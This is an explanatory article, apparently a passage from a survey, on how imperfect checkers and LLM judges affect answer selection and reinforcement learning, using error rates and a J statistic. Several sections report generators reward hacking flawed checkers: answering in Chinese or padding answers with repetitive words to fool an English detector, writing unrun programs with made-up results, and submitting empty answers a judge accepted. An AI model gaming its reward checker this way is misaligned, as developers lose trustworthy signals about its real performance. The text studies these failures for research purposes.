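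Iyengar proves that extra checks lower the limit on accuracy exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. In the example, false acceptances rise by 25% and true ones by 11%. This condition held for real language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on the science questions in GPQA. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

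Iyengar recommends measuring both the generator and the checker on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding how many answers to generate and how often to check them, because no simple rule works everywhere. Across seven benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

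### Training on a checker's verdicts

Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the generator. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every answer to a problem gets the same reward, the generator learns nothing from that problem.

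Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the quality of the verdicts with a single number:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

Right answers receive an average reward of 1 minus the false rejection rate, and wrong answers receive an average reward equal to the false acceptance rate. J is the difference between these averages. If a checker rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the averages are 0.7 and 0.1, so J is 0.6. A perfect checker would have a J of 1.

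Random errors largely cancel out over many answers, so right answers still receive more reward than wrong ones. The generator can't learn to cause errors that follow no pattern, so it still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If J is 0, the verdicts contain no information, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that training behaved this way in programming experiments by Rad and colleagues. The type of error also mattered. At a J of 0.3, the generator scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a checker without errors.

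Errors that follow a pattern are different. In the ward's rota example, the checker tests only that no nurse works two consecutive nights and ignores the rule that C must work night three. On random rotas, it accepts all the correct ones and 22% of the wrong ones, so J is high, at 0.78. A generator trained against it would learn to avoid consecutive nights, and its share of correct rotas would rise from 10% to about 33%. It would then stop improving, because every rota it produced would earn the full reward, whether or not C worked night three. The checker would accept all of the generator's wrong rotas, so J would fall to 0.

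### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such patterns by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect checker.

| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
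| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain word | Accuracy stops rising too early or collapses, depending on the word |

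A generator can learn to avoid false rejections and still get sums right. One checker rejected answers in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the English detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

A checker that accepts wrong answers gives a model no reward for correcting them. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637, and a checker that tolerates a 10% error accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6. After about 50 training steps, the checker was accepting nearly all of the wrong answers, so right and wrong answers earned the same reward and the models had nothing more to learn from.

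The model could add one of the two words in the main experiment to its normal working, and it still reasoned mostly correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker. The other word belonged to a different way of answering, in which the model wrote a program, didn't run it and made up the result. Training rewarded this habit, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

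Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the behaviour that accompanies an error is before training, and to whether answers that show it are better or worse than average. In tests with many different short phrases, common behaviours led to collapse when they came with worse answers and to a plateau when they came with better ones. Rare behaviours that came with worse answers usually disappeared before the generator could learn to use them.

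The checker's initial error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well training will go. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, so that it tolerated errors only above the right answer or only below it. The checker then made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that a model that can't calculate exactly does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is no longer the right answer once the range extends in only one direction instead of equally in both.

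These experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial errors, but checkers with natural errors have caused similar failures. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. The generator collapsed in five of ten training runs, mostly because it had learned to submit an empty answer, which the judge accepted. Huang and colleagues' generative verifier also failed during training, but their discriminative verifier, which had been harder to fool with superficial patterns, did not.

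### When an imperfect checker was good enough

Researchers have successfully trained generators with poor checkers in several studies. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for just 30% of the questions, which J alone would not have predicted.

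Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the two kinds of random error separately while training a model to write programs. The table shows the best average reward from unit tests that each run reached:

| False rejection rate | False acceptance rate 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

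False acceptances alone or false rejections alone did little damage, even at a rate of 50%. When both rates were 50%, the verdicts were no better than coin flips, yet the score still reached 0.781. This suggests that training accounted for only a small part of the scores, so the experiment had little room to show harm. Each figure is also the best score from its run, so a later decline would not appear. The researchers used a single random seed and say that the results don't establish whether false acceptances or false rejections are worse in general.

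In the same study, Gupta and Joshi got a less encouraging result with a real checker. Training stalled at a reward of 0.704 when the checker was a language model with 4 billion parameters, but reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model.

Their survey suggests several conditions under which an imperfect checker is likely to be good enough:

- The errors are random, or the generator can't learn to cause them. In one study, weak unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems.
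- Right answers still earn clearly more than wrong ones. In another study, judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved the generator, and those at 81% or below made it worse than before training.
- There is enough time to make up for slower learning. With a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

A gain on the MATH-500 benchmark is poor evidence that the checker used in training was good enough. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points when researchers gave it random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen may have seen the test questions before, but researchers still disagree about the explanation.

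Occasionally using a perfect checker can make up for a faulty one. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker in one of every ten training steps, accuracy no longer stalled, though the models learned more slowly. To prevent a collapse, the researchers had to use it in every second step. In most cases, the models kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so nearly all useful learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.
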